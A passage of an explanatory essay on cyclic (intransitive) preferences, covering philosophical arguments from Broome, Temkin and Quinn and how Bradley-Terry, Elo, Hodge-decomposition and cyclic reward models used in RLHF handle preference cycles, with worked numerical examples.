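Unrestricted redescription would also get rid of the money pump. The eater could say that they dislike "mushrooms minus a penny when I could have kept mushrooms for free" more than any other slice. Gustafsson points out that every apparent violation of a rule of rationality would then disappear if we described the outcomes finely enough.

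The philosopher John Broome proposed a limit on redescribing options in *Weighing Goods* (1991). On his view, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson uses a similar rule, under which two outcomes are the same exactly when a rational person must be indifferent between them.

In a standard example, a man choosing a holiday prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. It is reasonable to care about being a coward, so Broome's limit allows "home" and "home after avoiding the mountains out of fear" to count as different options. The man can then rank home first, Rome second, mountaineering third and cowardly home last.

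This redescription still constrains the man's preferences. He prefers home to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, so he ought to prefer home to mountaineering whenever staying at home would not be cowardly. That might be the case if he had already proved his courage on another mountain. If he still chose the mountains then, his preferences would form a cycle that this redescription does not remove.

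Broome's limit gives sensible results in most of the earlier examples. In the $10 dice game, "die a against die b" and "die a against die c" are different options because they have different chances of winning. A feeding place that sometimes has no food is more useful to an animal with a reliable place to fall back on, so "place a with b nearby" can have its own utility. The pizza eater's options can't be redescribed this way, because onions taste the same whichever topping the seller takes away.

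Other cases depend on what it is reasonable to care about. Someone who wins $200 may feel worse if the gamble they turned down would have paid $300. The cycle in those gambles disappears only if that disappointment is a good reason for a preference, because then "$200 when the other gamble paid $300" counts as a separate option. Someone applying Broome's limit has to settle this before saying whether the preferences are transitive, so they need opinions about what matters as well as a record of choices. Gustafsson accepts this and says his own restriction departs from a purely formal theory of decisions.

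### Keeping the cycle

Some philosophers argue that a cycle can be reasonable even when the rejected option makes no difference to what the person gets. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. He thinks choice is essentially comparative, and argues from the idea that the importance of a difference need not be proportional to its size.

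Consider a tenant with three flats to choose from:

- a costs $900 a month and has a 50-minute commute.
- b costs $1,000 and has a 40-minute commute.
- c costs $1,100 and has a 30-minute commute.

Each of the tenant's preferences sounds sensible. The tenant thinks that ten extra minutes hardly matter but that twenty are a serious burden. They prefer a to b and b to c because each choice saves $100 and adds only ten minutes. They prefer c to a because saving twenty minutes is worth more to them than $200.

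But the tenant will have to sit through the minutes however they compare the flats. The twenty-minute difference between c and a is made up of the ten minutes between c and b and the ten between b and a. If the twenty minutes are worth more than $200, at least one of the tens must be worth more than $100, and the tenant was wrong to ignore it. If the second ten minutes are much worse than the first, for example, the tenant should prefer b to a, which breaks the cycle.

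Baumann's argument is more convincing where comparison itself creates the value, as in a contest. But redescribing the options usually removes the cycle in those cases too, so his conclusion is rarely needed.

In *Rethinking the Good* (2012), Larry Temkin makes the stronger claim that "better than" may itself fail to be transitive. If he is right, someone's preferences could form a cycle because they always prefer the better of two outcomes.

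Temkin's best-known argument starts with a short period of torture and a slightly milder pain that lasts several times as long. The longer pain seems worse. But it seems better than a pain that is slightly milder again and several times longer, and the same holds at every step until the pain is only a mild ache that lasts for an enormously long life. Yet most people would choose the ache over the torture. Temkin's explanation is that different considerations matter for different pairs. When two pains are almost equally intense, their length decides which is worse, but a mild ache is never worse than torture, however long it lasts.

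In 2003 Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve replied that someone with a utility function could agree with much of this. Suppose a person measures how bad a pain is by multiplying its intensity by 2 − 1/d, where d is its length in years. A one-year pain of intensity 100 scores 100. A two-year pain is worse if its intensity is above about 67, a four-year pain above about 57, and an eight-year pain above about 53. This person can always find a milder, longer pain that is worse than the first, but its intensity will always be above 50, so the sequence never reaches the mild ache. Binmore and Voorhoeve compared the argument to Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles seems unable to catch a tortoise because he always has another, smaller distance to run.

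Temkin can avoid this by making every step an equal drop in intensity, so that a hundred steps do reach the ache. Anyone with a utility function must then reject at least one step, and it is hard to say which. The intuition about each small step now conflicts with the intuition about torture and a mild ache, and neither is very reliable when the pains last longer than anyone has ever lived. Rejecting one step in a hundred seems more plausible than giving up the idea that outcomes can be ranked, but this doesn't prove that they can be.

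Warren Quinn's example doesn't depend on such lifetimes. In it, a man gets $10,000 for each setting he turns up on a pain device. Quinn thought the man's preferences understandable, since he can hardly feel each increase and the money is real, but advised choosing a reasonable stopping point in advance and keeping to it. At that point the next $10,000 will look just as attractive as the last, so Gustafsson would object that the man is choosing against his own preference. That objection is less persuasive here than it was with pizza, because a man who reconsiders every week ends up in agony.

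One can also question the preferences. A thousand increases earn the man $10 million. If he would give it all back to be free of the pain, then the pain is at least as bad for him as losing $10 million, an average of at least $10,000 for each increase. If the harms of the increases add up, some increases must not be worth the money. A defender of the cycle will say that the harms don't add up, because an increase the man cannot feel does him no harm.

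Gustafsson helps to answer this by pointing out that people can tell two options apart indirectly, by comparing each with a third. The coffee drinker cannot tell 7 grams of sugar from 8, but only the cup with 7 grams tastes different from a cup with 9. In the same way, the man might not be able to tell setting 500 from setting 501 directly, but might find that 501 hurts more than setting 450 while 500 does not. If he tried out the settings before he began, he could use such comparisons to find the increases that were not worth $10,000.

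## Fit a single score and measure what it misses

A program that fits Bradley-Terry scores returns a score for every option even when the choices contain a cycle, noticed or not. The scores can look sensible and still predict the wrong winner for one of the pairs. The size of the error depends on how strong the cycle is and which pairs people happened to compare.

### A cycle with and without its third pair

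Take the person who chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, each 70% of the time. Each option is chosen 70% of the time against one alternative and 30% against the other, so if the data contain equal numbers of choices from each pair, all three options get the same fitted score. The model therefore predicts 50% for every pair.

The single-score model's average log loss (the loss usually used to train reward models) is 0.693, the same as predicting 50% for every pair. A model that gave the preferred option in each pair a 70% chance of being chosen would have a loss of 0.611. No model could do better on average, because the remaining loss comes from the person's own inconsistency. Someone indifferent among the three options would also get equal scores, so you can't tell indifference from a strong cycle by the scores alone.

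If the researcher never offers a with c, scores of 0.847 for a, 0 for b and −0.847 for c reproduce the other two shares exactly, and the loss is 0.611, the best possible. But the difference between a and c is then 1.695, so the model predicts that the person will choose a over c 84.5% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. On that pair the model's loss would be 1.35, nearly twice that of a coin toss.

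The ranking also depends on which pair is missing, even though the person's preferences stay the same. Without the comparison of a and c, the fitted order is a, b, c. Without the comparison of a and b, it is b, c, a, and without the comparison of b and c, it is c, a, b.

Adding a few choices between a and c does little to correct the scores. If the researcher offers that pair a tenth as often as each of the others, the model still predicts a 78% chance of choosing a over c. Its average loss is 0.64, only 0.03 above the best possible, because the badly predicted pair makes up little of the data. Testing the model on held-out choices from the same mixture of pairs would give the same reassuring result.

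A few choices between a and c are enough to detect the problem, though, if they are examined separately from the other pairs. In ten such choices, the person has a 95% chance of picking a five times or fewer. Under the model fitted without that pair, the chance is about 1%.

The comparisons used to train a reward model can't contain a cycle for a prompt if people compare only two answers to it. With three answers, a cycle can appear only if people compare all three pairs. A low loss on data that rarely include all three pairs is therefore weak evidence that people's preferences are transitive.

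Cycles can still harm such a reward model, because it applies what it learns from one prompt to others. Suppose people prefer brief answers to thorough ones, thorough answers to friendly ones, and friendly answers to brief ones. Even if each prompt shows only one of these pairs, the model will predict some pairs badly across many similar prompts. Developers could easily mistake these errors for carelessness or disagreement among the labellers.

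Asking each labeller to rank three answers would fill in the missing pairs, but a ranking can't contain a cycle, so it would hide any cyclic preferences the labeller had. Rankings are more useful for studying disagreement between labellers. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that identifying the different types of labeller in a group requires rankings of at least three answers, not just pairwise comparisons.

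### Scores for the jays

The gray jays that took raisins from wire tubes are a less tidy example. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores for their average choices are 0.26 for a, 0.15 for b and −0.41 for c.

| | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| **a over b** | 71% | 53% |
| **b over c** | 82% | 64% |
| **a over c** | 48% | 66% |

Every prediction is wrong by 18 percentage points. Option a has the highest score and c the lowest, so the most extreme prediction is for a over c, the pair on which the birds were nearly indifferent. The log loss is 0.662, compared with 0.693 for a coin toss and 0.589 for a model that predicts all three shares correctly. The scores therefore achieve only about 30% of the possible improvement over a coin toss.

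### Why the scores follow the average win rate

The three errors are the same size for a reason. At the best fit, a slight change to any one score cannot reduce the loss. When the data contain every pair equally often, this happens only if each option's predicted wins match its actual wins in total. For option a, with the sum running over all its rivals b:

sum of predicted p(a,b) = sum of actual p(a,b)

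With three options, if the prediction for a over b is 18 points too low, the prediction for a over c must be 18 points too high to keep a's total right. To keep the totals for b and c right, the prediction for b over c must also be off by 18 points.

The same condition determines the order of the scores. If a has a higher score than b, the model predicts that a will beat b more than half the time and do better than b against every other option, so a's predicted average win rate is higher than b's. Since predicted and actual averages are equal, a's actual average is higher too. Whether or not the data contain a cycle, the fitted scores therefore rank the options by Borda score, which is each option's average win rate against the others. The jays' Borda scores are 59.5% for a, 55.5% for b and 35% for c, in the same order as the fitted scores. In the 70% cycle, every option has a Borda score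 of 50%.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) with the equivalent result for RLHF. The result requires that each option have a separate, freely adjustable score and face the same mix of rivals, though some options can be more common than others. If a developer draws both answers in every pair at random from the same source, the fitted scores rank answers by how often each would beat a random answer from that source. This ranking can differ from the majority's choice between two particular answers.

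The fitted order can change with how often each pair is offered. Suppose the researcher had offered the jays the choice between a and c twice as often as either of the other pairs. The jays choose a less often against c than against b, so a's score would fall slightly below b's. The model would then predict that the jays choose a over b 49% of the time, although they still do so 71% of the time.

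Such imbalances are common outside experiments. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, note that low-rated and high-rated players seldom meet on the chess website Lichess. The two groups' relative ratings therefore depend mostly on games against players in between.

If Bradley-Terry scores fit every pair exactly, they don't depend on how often each pair appears. One can therefore check the scores by giving some pairs more weight and fitting again. If the order changes by more than sampling error would explain, the scores are a poor summary of the preferences. According to Dong and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) showed that a suitable reweighting can also make a reward model respect pairwise majorities, which roughly means following them whenever they form a ranking.

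### Splitting the log-odds

The log loss shows how much the scores miss, but doesn't separate the part of the preferences that scores can represent from the part that they can't. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, do this with a method from geometry called the Hodge decomposition. It can use the log-odds of each choice:

L(a,b) = ln( p(a,b) / p(b,a) )

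In the Bradley-Terry model, L(a,b) is simply the difference between the two scores, s(a) − s(b). As with any utility function, the three differences round a cycle add up to zero, so scores cannot reproduce any other total. For three options compared equally often, the method works like this:

1. Add L(a,b), L(b,c) and L(c,a).
2. Divide the sum by three. This is the cyclic remainder, which is the same for all three pairs.
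3. Subtract the remainder from each of the log-odds. What is left adds up to zero, so it can be written as differences between scores.

For the jays, the sum is 2.49 and the remainder is 0.83. The figures in the table are rounded.

| | Log-odds | From scores | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a over b** | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| **b over c** | 1.52 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| **c over a** | 0.08 | −0.75 | 0.83 |

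Sharing the sum equally among the pairs makes the squared remainder as small as possible. The squares of the two parts then add up to the squares of the original log-odds, so each part has a definite share of the total. For the jays, the squared log-odds add up to 3.11, and the remainder accounts for 2.07 of that, or about two thirds.

The scores from this method differ slightly from the Bradley-Terry scores because it minimises squared errors in the log-odds rather than minimising the log loss. They predict 52%, 67% and 68% for the three pairs, compared with 53%, 64% and 66% before.

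In the 70% cycle, each of the log-odds is 0.847 and so is the remainder, so the scores are all equal. In rock-paper-scissors the log-odds are infinite, because paper always beats rock, but Jiang and colleagues also allow a different measure, the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. This is 1 for each of the three wins, so the sum is 3, the remainder is 1, and the scores are again all equal. On this measure, though, even a perfectly reliable ranking has a remainder. If a always beats b, b always beats c, and a always beats c, the values for a against b, b against c, and c against a are 1, 1 and −1. They add up to 1, so the remainder is one third, which accounts for a ninth of the sum of the squares.

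Three options form a cycle when the remainder is larger than the score difference on every pair where the two have opposite signs. For the jays, the only such pair is c over a, where the remainder (0.83) is just larger than the score difference (0.75). If the birds had chosen a over c 52% of the time instead of 48%, their average choices would have formed a ranking. The remainder would still have made up 58% of the squared log-odds, so a large remainder doesn't prove there is a cycle.

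Sampling error also produces a remainder. With 20 choices per pair and shares of around 70%, chance typically moves the cycle's sum up or down by about 0.85. A sum of 1.5 from so few choices could easily come from someone whose preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

With more than three options, Jiang and colleagues find the scores by least squares, giving more weight to pairs with more comparisons. They then split what the scores miss into a part from loops of three options and a part that comes only from longer loops. The second part can exist only when some pairs were never compared. For example, if people compare a with b, b with c, c with d, and d with a, but never a with c or b with d, their preferences could form a cycle of four even though no group of three has been fully compared. If people have compared every pair and the log-odds around every group of three add up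 to zero, one set of scores fits all the data.

When most of the remainder comes from groups of three, the overall ranking may still be useful. Jiang and colleagues imagine many gourmets who disagree about the order of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and also about the order of caviar, foie gras and truffles. Nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The scores would separate the two groups correctly, but the order within each group would be unreliable.

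They found a problem of this kind among six films in a set of Netflix ratings. *Witness* and *October Sky* had almost the same score, so even a small remainder was enough to outweigh the difference.

### A poor fit without a cycle

Elo ratings, which chess players use to measure their strength, are based on the Bradley-Terry formula with a different scale. Bertrand and colleagues show that they can rank players wrongly even when there is no cycle. Their example has three players, with win rates that can vary. Suppose a beats b 60% of the time, a beats c 60% of the time, and b beats c 90% of the time. Player a is the favourite in both of their matches, and the ranking is clearly a, b, c. With equal numbers of games between each pair, however, the best fit puts b first:

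| | Actual | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| **a over b** | 60% | 46% |
| **b over c** | 90% | 76% |
| **a over c** | 60% | 74% |

This happens because b has a higher Borda score than a. Player b wins 65% of games on average, helped by frequent wins over c, while a wins 60%. In general, if a beats both rivals with probability γ and b beats c with probability δ, b gets the higher score whenever δ is greater than 3γ − 1. The cyclic remainder makes up 31% of the squared log-odds in this example, even though the preferences contain no cycle.

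Whether this is a mistake depends on what the scores are for. Someone who relied on them to bet on a match between a and b would lose money, but someone looking for the player with the best record against the others would be right to pick b.

Bertrand and colleagues also tested how well Elo ratings predict results as a game becomes more cyclic. They took one game that Elo ratings fit exactly and another that is fully cyclic, and mixed their log-odds in different proportions. They then fitted the ratings to four-fifths of the results and predicted the rest. Without any of the cyclic game, the predictions were almost perfect. The typical error (the root mean square) was about 10 percentage points when the cyclic game made up a quarter of the mixture, 19 at a half and 28 for the cyclic game alone. The errors were almost the same on the results used to fit the ratings, so overfitting did not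 cause them.

Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, found a way to make Elo ratings rank the players correctly whenever there are no cycles or ties. Before fitting the ratings, they transform the win rates so that large and small advantages become nearly equal. If x is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, they replace it with

tanh(βx) / β

where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1, and β is a number large enough to flatten the differences. With β = 10, the win rates of 60%, 60% and 90% become 54.8%, 54.8% and 55%. Player a now has the highest average, at 54.8%, followed by b at 50.1%, so the fitted order is a, b, c. The last step is to convert the model's predictions back to the original scale.

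This transformation never changes which player is the favourite, so it can't remove a cycle. If a set of true win rates still doesn't fit any ranking after a strong enough transformation, the cause is a cycle or a tie. When the number of games is limited, a 51% majority may be due to chance, but the method treats it almost like a 90% one.

### More detailed reward models

A reward model usually converts the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and calculates the score from that list, so developers can't freely adjust the score of each answer. If two answers to the same prompt have the same representation, they must get the same score. Dong and colleagues studied what happens when the representation becomes detailed enough to distinguish more answers.

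They start with the excess loss, which is the reward model's log loss minus the lowest loss that any model could achieve. They prove that it is exactly the sum of two parts:

- The embedding loss is the cost of treating different answers as the same.
- The agreement cost is the cost of using scores that don't match the win rates between the answers, or groups of answers, that the representation can distinguish.

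A more detailed representation reduces the embedding loss but can increase the agreement cost by separating answers whose win rates form a cycle. Dong and colleagues also prove that, under some conditions, the agreement cost has a lower bound that grows with the square of the sum of log-odds around each group of three answers. Jiang and colleagues use the same sum.

Their simplest example has three answers, with a preferred to b, b to c, and c to a, each two thirds of the time. Answer a has one feature, b has a different one, and c has both. A representation that records only the first feature does not distinguish a from c, so the model must predict 50% for that pair, although people choose c two thirds of the time. Recording both features distinguishes all three answers, but no single score per answer can fit the cycle.

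In this example, the best scores predict 50% for every pair whether the representation has one feature or both, and the excess loss is 0.057 per comparison in either case. That loss is all embedding loss with one feature and all agreement cost with both.

The tradeoff is therefore weaker than it sounds. If the detailed representation contains everything in the simpler one, any score based on the simpler one can also be calculated from the detailed one. Adding detail can increase the agreement cost, but not the lowest total loss on the same data.

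Dong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the most detailed representation can be worse than a simpler one. In their experiments with ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Cycles alone cannot explain this. One possible cause is that the program stopped before finding the best scores. Their minimum for the loss also applies only to scores whose predictions are no further from 50% than the actual win rates. For the jays, this restriction would limit the prediction for a over c to between 48% and 52%, which excludes the best Bradley-Terry fit of 66%.

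A more detailed representation may still do worse on new comparisons, because it can overfit more easily. But these experiments measured the loss on the full dataset, so they don't test this.

The cycles in this theory come from combining different people's preferences, since Dong and colleagues assume that each annotator has a utility function and makes random errors. The joke and sushi data also come from individual ratings and rankings, which cannot contain cycles. As with Elo ratings, a positive agreement cost doesn't prove that even the combined preferences contain a cycle. In the three-player chess example, each player has a separate score, so the whole excess loss of 0.048 is agreement cost.

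The same two-part division applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Raheja and Pochhi explain that DPO has an implicit reward, based on how much more likely the trained model is to give an answer than a reference model is. Every answer still has a single score, so leaving out the reward model doesn't solve the problem of cycles.

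Developers whose reward model fits poorly can check whether embedding loss or agreement cost makes up more of the loss. If it is mostly embedding loss, a more detailed representation can help. If it is mostly agreement cost, they could record who made each comparison and test whether separate scores for different groups of people fit better. If the problem also appears in one person's repeated choices, they need a model that can represent more than a difference between two scores.

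## Fit a model that can represent the cycle

A utility function gives an option the same number whatever the alternative is. To represent a cycle, a model has to give a number to each pair instead, which is what a two-argument preference function does. Its value v(a,b) is positive when the person prefers a to b, zero when they are indifferent and negative when they prefer b. It satisfies

v(a,b) = −v(b,a)

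so swapping the options changes only the sign. The logistic function can turn v(a,b) into a choice probability, just as it does with the difference between two Bradley-Terry scores. For the person who chooses round the cycle with probability 0.7, v(a,b), v(b,c) and v(c,a) are each 0.847, and the model reproduces all three shares exactly.

Utility functions are the special case in which v(a,b) = u(a) − u(b). The values around any three options then add up to zero. Conversely, if they add up to zero for every three options, a utility function exists. One such function is u(a) = v(a,o), where o is any fixed option. Since v(a,b) + v(b,o) + v(o,a) = 0, it follows that v(a,b) = v(a,o) − v(b,o) = u(a) − u(b). A nonzero sum doesn't guarantee a cycle, though, as the example of the three chess players showed.

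An unrestricted function v(a,b) can match any set of pairwise preferences, so it explains none of them. Fifty options make 1,225 pairs, and if each pair has its own unrelated number, knowing 1,224 of them doesn't help predict the last. A useful model needs a rule for calculating v(a,b) from features of a and b.

### Cycles in older theories of choice

The formula that compared the burger, salmon and lentils, which Tversky called the additive difference model, is one such rule. Counting criteria is not the only version of it that produces a cycle. Suppose the function f takes the square root of each difference in scores and keeps its sign, so that large differences still count for more than small ones, but less than proportionally. Lentils are 7 points worse than the burger on taste and 2 points better on each of the other criteria, so

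v(lentils, burger) = −√7 + √2 + √2 = 0.18

In the same way, the burger beats salmon by 1.15 and salmon beats lentils by 1.41. The preferences form a cycle even though this person considers the size of every difference.

Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, applies a similar rule to gambles. Possible outcomes replace the criteria, and each counts in proportion to its probability:

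v(a,b) = p₁r(a₁, b₁) + p₂r(a₂, b₂) + …

Here p₁ is the probability of the first outcome, a₁ and b₁ are what the two gambles pay if it occurs, and r(x,y) is how the person values getting x when they could have had y. For the person whose choices among three gambles formed a cycle, two leads of $100 mattered more than one deficit of $200. But regret theory usually assumes that doubling a disappointment more than doubles its weight. If r is the square of x − y, with the sign of x − y, the $200 deficit counts four times as much as a $100 lead, so it outweighs both leads together and the person's preferences cycle in the opposite direction.

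Regret theory compares what two gambles pay in the same outcome, so it depends on how their results are linked. Peter Fishburn's skew-symmetric bilinear utility, also from 1982, uses only the probability of each prize. It calculates v by comparing every prize in one gamble with every prize in the other, weighting each comparison by the product of the two probabilities, and adding the results. "Skew-symmetric" means that swapping the gambles changes the sign of v. "Bilinear" means that v is a probability-weighted average over the prizes in each gamble. For the three dice, if a higher roll counts as 1 and a lower roll as −1, v(a,b) is 5/9 − 4/9, or 1/9, and so are v(b,c) and v(c,a). If the comparison uses the difference between the two rolls instead, all three values are zero, because every die averages 5.

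In all three theories, the cycle disappears when the comparison inside the sum is a difference between two utilities, because the sum then separates into a total for a minus a total for b. In practice, all three also need someone to supply the criteria or the prizes. Written answers come with neither, so a model of preferences between them has to learn the relevant features from comparisons of the answers.

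### Answers as points on a circle

The General Preference Model, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns features of this kind. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, explain how it works and where it falls short. The model turns each answer, read together with its prompt, into an arrow, and calculates v from the two arrows. In the simplest version the arrows lie in a plane and have length 1, so each answer is a point on a circle and

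v(a,b) = sin(angle of b − angle of a)

The sine is positive for angles between 0° and 180°, so each answer beats those less than half a turn ahead of it and loses to those less than half a turn behind.

In the cycle of brief, thorough and friendly answers, each beats the next, and the friendly answer beats the brief one. The model can represent this with the brief answer at 0°, the thorough one at 120° and the friendly one at 240°, so that each is 120° behind the answer it beats. The sine of 120° is 0.866, which the logistic function converts to a choice probability of 0.70 for all three preferences, almost exactly matching the 70% cycle.

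The same circle can represent a ranking. If the three answers are at 0°, 30° and 60°, the first beats the second 62% of the time, the second beats the third 62% of the time, and the first beats the third 70% of the time. Points form a ranking when they all lie within half of the circle, so a cycle needs points that are spread more widely than that.

The 70% figure assumes that the score is the sine alone. In training, Huang and colleagues divide the score by 0.1, which would raise the probability to 99.98%. They also multiply it by a factor that the model calculates from the prompt, so the model can still represent mild cycles. If the arrows can differ in length, the score is the sine times both lengths, and arrows in a plane can match any three choice probabilities exactly, including the jays'. Matching three probabilities is therefore no evidence for this version of the model, so it needs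 testing on larger sets.

An alternative is to train a language model to read both answers together and predict which one people prefer. Such a model can also represent cycles, but comparing every pair among 100 answers would take 4,950 readings. The General Preference Model reads each answer once, then compares each pair with simple arithmetic.

A plane can't represent a fourth answer, d, that beats all three answers in the cycle. Wherever d goes on the circle, its scores against points at 0°, 120° and 240° add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. For example, an answer halfway between the friendly one and the brief one beats the brief answer, ties with the thorough one and loses to the friendly one. Other cycles have the same problem. For d to beat every answer in a cycle, they would all have to lie within the half of the circle ahead of d, but points within half a circle form a ranking,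 so they can't form a cycle.

For the same reason, no answer in a two-dimensional model can lose to all three of the brief, thorough and friendly answers. The model therefore can't represent a blank page, which should lose to all of them. This is a serious flaw in a model meant to measure quality.

Adding a second plane solves this problem. The three answers keep their positions in the first plane, where d has length zero. In the second plane, the three all point the same way, so they tie there, and d is a quarter turn behind them. This gives d a score of 1 against each of them, so it wins 73% of the time.

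Huang and colleagues claim that no fixed number of dimensions can represent every cycle. Their proof isn't convincing as it stands, because it repeats the same circle in every plane and then shows that there is no room for a dominant answer. One larger circle in a single plane gives the same scores and leaves the other planes free. The claim still seems right, because a more complicated set of preferences can need every available dimension.

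### Add a score for overall quality

Huang and colleagues' solution, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, gives every answer an ordinary score r as well as an arrow:

v(a,b) = r(a) − r(b) + cyclic part

The cyclic part is the General Preference Model's score for the pair. Suppose the brief, thorough and friendly answers each have r = 0 and the blank page has r = −2. The three answers still form a cycle, because their equal r values cancel. The blank page loses to each of them by at least 1, because its r is lower by 2 and the sine can offset at most 1 of that. A correct answer with r = 2 would likewise beat all three by at least 1.

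Like the Hodge decomposition, this divides preferences into a ranking and a cyclic remainder. It separates the two fully only if the arrows average to zero across answers. In one trained model the average arrow was about (0.13, −0.51), roughly half the length of a single arrow, so the cyclic part contained some of the ranking too. Its size therefore doesn't measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

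A larger General Preference Model could also represent everything the hybrid can. If arrows can have any length, putting each answer at the point (r, 1) in an extra plane gives exactly r(a) − r(b). Any advantage must come from the hybrid being easier to train or generalising better.

To test it on cycles, Huang and colleagues built some from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with four answers each. A language model had rated every answer on qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. The researchers picked three answers that each beat another on a different quality, and used that quality to label which answer in the pair was preferred, so that the three preferences formed a cycle. They then added a fourth answer that beat the other three on all of those qualities.

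On these data, the models first learned to recognise the dominant answer, which raised their accuracy from 50% to about 75%, and then learned the cycle, which raised it towards 100%. The first stage ends near 75% because three of the six pairs include the dominant answer, and a model that guesses the other three gets half of them right on average. The hybrid finished this stage sooner than a four-dimensional General Preference Model and ended with higher accuracy. The two-dimensional version failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the geometry.

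The researchers produced the cycles in this experiment by changing the criterion from pair to pair, so the results show that the hybrid can learn a cycle when there is one, but not that people have cyclic preferences.

They also tested the models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a reward model must usually pick the best of four answers. The table gives average accuracy over the benchmark's six categories for reward models built on two language models.

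| | Gemma-2B-it | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| **Bradley-Terry** | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| **General Preference Model, 2 dimensions** | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| **General Preference Model, 4 dimensions** | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| **Hybrid, 2 dimensions and a score** | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| **Hybrid, 4 dimensions and a score** | 57.12% | 70.67% |

The smaller hybrid beats the best alternative by a small margin, 1.23 percentage points with Gemma and 0.85 with Llama. Some categories have only one or two hundred questions, so the choice of questions alone could move a model's average by about 1.3 points. Comparing models on the same questions removes only some of that noise. Design details matter about as much as the cyclic part. With Llama, for example, letting the arrows in the larger hybrid have any length raised its average by 0.58 points.

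Huang and colleagues emphasise the hybrid's results in the Ties category, where several answers are equally correct. The percentages there are consistent with 102 questions, which would mean the hybrid beat the next best model by one question in each column.

A higher score on this benchmark is also weak evidence of cycles, because most of its questions have one right answer that should beat all the others, and a model that gives each answer a single score can represent that. The hybrid's extra flexibility may have helped for another reason, such as making training easier.

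### Several rankings instead of a cycle

A different approach keeps transitive preferences but allows more than one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, apply it to the choices that language models make themselves. Before each choice, the model in effect draws one of several rankings, like the person whose mood switches among abc, bca and cab. If ranking k has weight πₖ and scores sₖ, the choice probability is

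p(a,b) = sum over k of πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × logistic(sₖ(a) − sₖ(b))]

αₖ is the probability that a choice is random rather than based on the ranking. With one ranking and no random choices, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

Chawla and colleagues asked seven openly available language models to compare 50 items in pairs in each of four tasks. The models had to choose the funnier joke, the city with more people, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a self-driving car should sacrifice. Every pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings.

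The choices of one model, GPT-OSS 20B, included a clear cycle. It sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers tested whether a single ranking with random noise could explain such results by measuring how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. In nearly every case the shortfall was larger than they expected from one ranking, and it remained when they analysed each wording and order separately. However, choices can fail this condition without containing a cycle, so the shortfall does not by itself establish that the choices were cyclic.

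The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings and tested how well it predicted pairs left out of the fitting. The mixture usually did at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on half-lives and the self-driving car. But the researchers compared it only with single-ranking models, and a model with a cyclic part might have predicted those pairs just as well.

The human data for the self-driving car give some support to interpreting the rankings as different sets of values. In the best fit, one ranking with a weight of 59% protected children and pregnant women, another with 26% protected law-abiding people of high status, and a third was harder to interpret. These choices came from many people, so we would expect several rankings if people simply disagree.

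The interpretation is less plausible for questions of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, 3rd in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. A mixture may predict the model's mistakes well, but it makes little sense to say that the model has several opinions about what counts as a large population.

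Pairwise choices also reveal little about which rankings are in the mixture. Suppose one person ranks three options abc half the time and cba the other half, and a second person ranks them bac half the time and cab the other half. Both people choose each option in every pair 50% of the time, and so does someone who tosses a coin. More repeats of the same pairs would not tell the three apart, because their underlying choice probabilities are identical.

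Different mixtures of rankings can produce the same shares. Three options, for example, have six rankings but only three pairs. With 50 items there are 1,225 pairs, and five lists of scores with their weights and error rates take only about 250 numbers, but the extra pairs help only if each ranking follows the Bradley-Terry formula. When Chawla and colleagues simulated data from their own model, they recovered up to four rankings reliably but did worse with five. The fit for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the self-driving car spreads its weight almost evenly over five rankings, the maximum allowed, so there is little reason to be confident in those rankings. The researchers also acknowledge that errors correlated between items could produce the same choices.

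Recording several answers given together would help, as it does in Birnbaum's true and error model. One could ask a language model for all three comparisons in a single reply. If the language model draws one ranking per reply, each reply should be transitive, and the different rankings should be directly visible. The risk is that having earlier answers in the context makes later ones consistent with them.

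A mixture and a circle make different predictions when a cycle is strong enough. The triangle inequality limits a mixture's sum of p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(c,a) to 2, but three points 120° apart on the circle give 2.11. If the sum is between 1.5 and 2, a mixture and a cyclic part may fit equally well, so there must be some other reason for choosing one. In the £10 set, the first-round choices of Butler and Pogrebna's students gave a sum above 2, so fitting them requires a model that can represent a preference cycle. However, Butler and Pogrebna had designed those lotteries to produce cycles.

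### Do comparisons of model answers need this?

A developer choosing a reward model would want to know how often one person's preferences among three answers to the same prompt form a cycle. The hybrid's results don't show this, because its cycles were artificial and most items in its benchmark have right answers. The rates from the food and lottery experiments are a poor substitute because they varied so much with the options.

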